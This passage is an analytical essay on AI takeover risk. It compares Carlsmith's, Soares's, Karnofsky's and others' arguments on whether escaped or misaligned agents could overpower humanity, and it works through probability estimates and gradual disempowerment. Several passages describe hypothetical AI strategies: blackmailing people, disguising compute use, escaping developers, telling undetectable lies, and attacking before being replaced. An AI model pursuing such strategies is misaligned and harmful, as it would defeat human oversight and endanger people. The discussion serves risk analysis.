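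The comparison with AI is also imperfect because blowing up a city takes someone who wants to do it, whereas a well-meaning developer could deploy a dangerous agent by mistake. That makes a first failure more likely, but we can't infer from it how much harm the failure would do.

Bostrom adds that a period of vulnerability can end if people find an affordable defence. AI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme, describes a similar period for AI, after somebody learns how to build powerful systems but before anybody learns how to build them safely. If ten actors each have a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 95% over thirty years but about 39% over five. The argument that risk builds up over decades therefore depends on defences remaining inadequate for that long.

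### Could one agent overpower everyone?

One agent would be enough only if it had a decisive strategic advantage over all the people and other AI systems that might oppose it. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares thinks such an advantage is likely. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that the main obstacle is the quality of an agent's thinking. He argues that an agent that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines, hire people over the internet to make the first parts, and let the machines spread until they were in everyone's blood and could kill everyone at once.

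Soares also expects an AI's abilities to jump as its thinking improves. He writes that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If he is right, an agent only slightly better than its predecessor might be able to do something nobody had prepared for.

Carlsmith finds the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing, but he doubts that technology usually works this way. The first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He also says that takeover scenarios are harder to construct without advanced biology, microscopic machines or nearly unlimited hacking. In his report, he notes that an agent could outperform every individual and still lose to large organisations with good technology. Developing a weapon may take laboratories, staff and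 repeated experiments, all of which are hard to hide.

Evidence from games supports both sides. In a comment on Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI points out that the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed what people had learned about the board game Go in 2,500 years after only about three days of practice against itself. But in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a different Go program that was stronger than any professional, using a weakness that researchers had found with the help of another program.

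*The bullseye framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts flaws like this, especially in tasks the agent wasn't trained for. The chess champion Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories, but they didn't make him worse at chess. Agents may not be trained to conquer the world, but a commenter replied that developers may well train them in planning, persuasion and hacking, which are much of what a takeover requires.

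### The time to attack and the time to defend

Philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of whether the first powerful agent could defeat a second one. Both agents want power. The second starts some time after the first, and each needs time to prepare, the first for an attack and the second for a defence. The first wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose one agent needs four months to prepare an attack and a second needs three months to prepare a defence. If the second agent is two months behind, its defence is ready after five months, which is too late. If it is two weeks behind, its defence is ready after three and a half months, and the attack fails. The time an agent takes to become powerful doesn't affect the outcome, as long as it is the same for both.

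Close competition therefore has a benefit in this model, because a close rival makes it harder for the leader's agent to overpower everyone. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues studied, the leader is tempted to neglect safety when a rival is close. The leading American companies are nearly level, so a second agent might appear within weeks. But a lag of weeks is still too long if an attack takes only days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example where someone expects the lag to be months and both preparation times to be days. With the probabilities they assign, the first agent wins at least 92% of the time.

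The second agent's survival might not help people much, because it could be misaligned too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think humanity is safer with many superintelligent agents than with one. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, humanity has a 10% chance of having an ally if a single agent wins, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the agents would be allies. That may not be enough to protect anyone, and they accept that people could become casualties of a long war between agents. Their judgement is tentative and depends on how often such agents would fight.

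### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a person. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first system that can do nearly all of a human's intellectual work could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each one, so their numbers could grow very quickly.

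Karnofsky doubts that switching off the computers would be enough to stop the AI copies. They might pay or blackmail people to rent buildings and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing normal work. He expects warning signs, but points out that a revolution can begin quickly after a long quiet period, once people see a chance to win together.

The estimate is several years old and depends on how much computing power the first such system needs. Karnofsky also assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems around the world coordinate against people, so his case doesn't show that one careless company's agent could win while everyone else's agents stayed loyal. An escaped agent would start with only the computing power it could steal or rent. If it got 1% of what its developer had, it could run millions of copies of itself, but its developer could run about a hundred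 times as many copies of a safer model.

### Defence by everyone else

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying on defence. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They think governments should concentrate more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, than on keeping AI out of dangerous hands. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also warn that limiting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, since a single failure could then affect everyone.

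This is a good answer to many kinds of misuse, and much of it would be worth doing even if dangerous agents never appeared. But it relies on slow adoption, which may hold back defenders more than attackers. A hospital needs a budget and staff training before it can use a new security tool, whereas an escaped agent doesn't need anyone to adopt it.

Defenders may also have more computing power, as Anthropic does compared with some of its Chinese rivals. If a careless company lost control of an agent, a careful rival with ten times the computing power could run ten copies of its own agent for each copy of the escaped one. But the rival would also need its computers for other work. If it used only 5% of them for defence, and the escaped agent controlled all of the careless company's computers, the escaped agent could outnumber the defenders two to one.

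The agents that broke out in 2026 came from leading companies, so the careless developer may be a leader rather than a follower. In that case, the dangerous agent could be the most capable one and have access to the largest data centres.

### Why the defence might fail

Defenders might share the attacker's flaw, as the last column of the opening table assumes. If half of each agent's 10% risk comes from a flaw common to all ten, the chance that at least half of them are misaligned rises from about 0.2% to 5%. A company is especially exposed if it uses copies of one model to guard other copies of it. Guards from several developers, trained in different ways, would be safer, but they wouldn't be fully independent because AI companies have copied so much from each other.

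Attacking may also be easier than defending, because a defender has to protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one. Better AI can help people write repairs faster without getting them onto every computer in time. In the Firefox test, for example, the repairs already existed but had not yet reached users. The attacker's advantage could be larger in biology, because people have to make, test and distribute a vaccine, while a virus spreads by itself.

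*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual remedy as layers of Swiss cheese, with each layer of defence covering holes in the others. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But the post warns that this fails if victory in one area, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover. Suppose defenders stop 99.9% of attacks in four such areas but only half in a fifth. An agent that attacks in the fifth area will succeed half the time, however good the other defences are.

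Defenders also need permission to act. The post compares a defensive AI to a security company, which may do little outside its clients' computers, and to the police, who can usually act only in their own country and after somebody has broken a law. An army can act abroad, but that could start a war. If the owner of a suspicious agent insists it is harmless, defenders may have no right to shut it down. An escaped agent would ignore such limits. Defenders have advantages too, including legal access to money, staff and help from the authorities, and the post leaves open who would win.

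Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that even good and powerful AI systems might fail to stop bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust them with the necessary powers. This distrust would be sensible, since people might be unable to tell a loyal defender from a misaligned agent asking for the same powers. Carlsmith warns that if making an agent safe also makes it less capable, careful people will have to defend themselves with agents weaker than the ones they are fighting.

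Some agents may attack before they are strong enough to win. An agent that expects its developer to replace it within months might try a takeover with a small chance of success, because waiting would give it no chance. Failed attempts would warn defenders, but Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as agents improve, because more capable agents can better judge which attempts people would catch. Punishing an agent for lying, for example, might teach it to tell only lies that nobody can detect.

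### A catastrophe without a decisive agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no agent has to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

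AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If it does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. People who earn less have less power as customers, and strikes achieve nothing if machines can replace the workers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change.

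In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer have much say in the future. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, though they give no probability or date.

All of this could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted. The share of work and decisions that people hand over would then matter much more than the chance of at least one dangerous agent. If labour's share of income fell by one percentage point a year, it would take thirty years to fall from 60% to 30%, and no single year or company would look like the failure. One careful company could not prevent the decline, because its rivals would take its customers.

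Slow change gives people time to respond, which a sudden attack would not. While they still have power, voters could tax AI profits and share out the money, much as Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Workers also kept earning a large share of national income as electricity and computers spread. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, while AI may be able to do nearly all work. They also doubt that payments alone would preserve people's influence.

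AI Safety Fundamentals mentions an intermediate case, in which a small share of businesses deploy misaligned agents that are only somewhat capable. None of these agents could defeat humanity alone, but together they might. The number of actors would matter in this case, although a single failure would not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In April 2021, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives a rough idea of how much less likely a catastrophe is than a serious failure.

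| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents that plan and understand power become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
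| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first four premises give about a 14% chance that misaligned agents do enormous damage. The last two give a 38% chance that this damage leads to an existential catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5%. A dangerous agent that people caught after it had done little damage would not satisfy the fourth premise, so the 14% is not an estimate of the chance that somebody deploys a dangerous agent.

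Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six hurricanes like Katrina, which would fall far short of ending human control. He thinks people might well stop the agents at that point, with product recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban. But he wouldn't count on the world to do better afterwards if it had already failed to prevent that much damage.

The number of actors matters most in the fourth step, the chance of a large failure, where Carlsmith mentions how many actors there are and how much their caution varies. If having enough actors raised this step from 65% to 95%, the final figure would rise only from 5.1% to 7.5%. If the fourth step stayed at 65% but the fifth, the chance that such a failure gets out of hand, rose from 40% to 90%, the final figure would be about 11.6%. On his numbers, whether people can contain a failure therefore matters more than whether having many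 actors makes one almost certain.

These estimates are old, and Carlsmith called them unstable when he made them. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but the report does not give new figures for each step. If capable agents were certain to be possible by 2070 and nothing else changed, his original total of 5.1% would become 7.9%.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups thought extinction was much less likely than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which would itself be far worse than a trillion dollars of damage.

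### Soares's objection

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method makes the answer too low because people like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near one half. At one half each, three steps multiply to 12.5% and six to about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. To illustrate the effect, Soares estimated his own probabilities for both versions of the argument and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

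Part of the problem is that the steps are related. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but whatever makes the first happen also guarantees the second. The chance of both is then 50%, not 25%. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people may not raise the later probabilities enough. He said he had considered raising his estimate for the fifth premise for this reason.

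A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. Three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, would give a total chance of about 14%. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that do not fit his premises, such as one that starts with an accidental deployment. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit his premises either, because it can happen without a misaligned agent.

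Soares also points out that survival can require several steps. In one example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is only 22.5%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely*, Soares lists many more things that must go right and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three, for example if they had less than twenty years but the problem was easy. He also thinks any story of an AI takeover needs at least a few separate steps, including the technology arriving and people failing to control it.

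Soares is right that the choice of steps can affect the answer, but his own two estimates differ by only eight points, so this explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of the disagreement is about the steps themselves, especially whether agents can do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. Soares thinks few agents will fall within that range because abilities will improve too suddenly. Carlsmith expects a wider range, with more chances to learn from failures.

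Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about whether people would learn from a disaster. Soares calls COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith points to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He imagines an agent that kills 50 million people before governments stop it by shutting down the internet, and he expects this to lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large data centres. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he doubts that an agent able to kill 50 million people would stop there.
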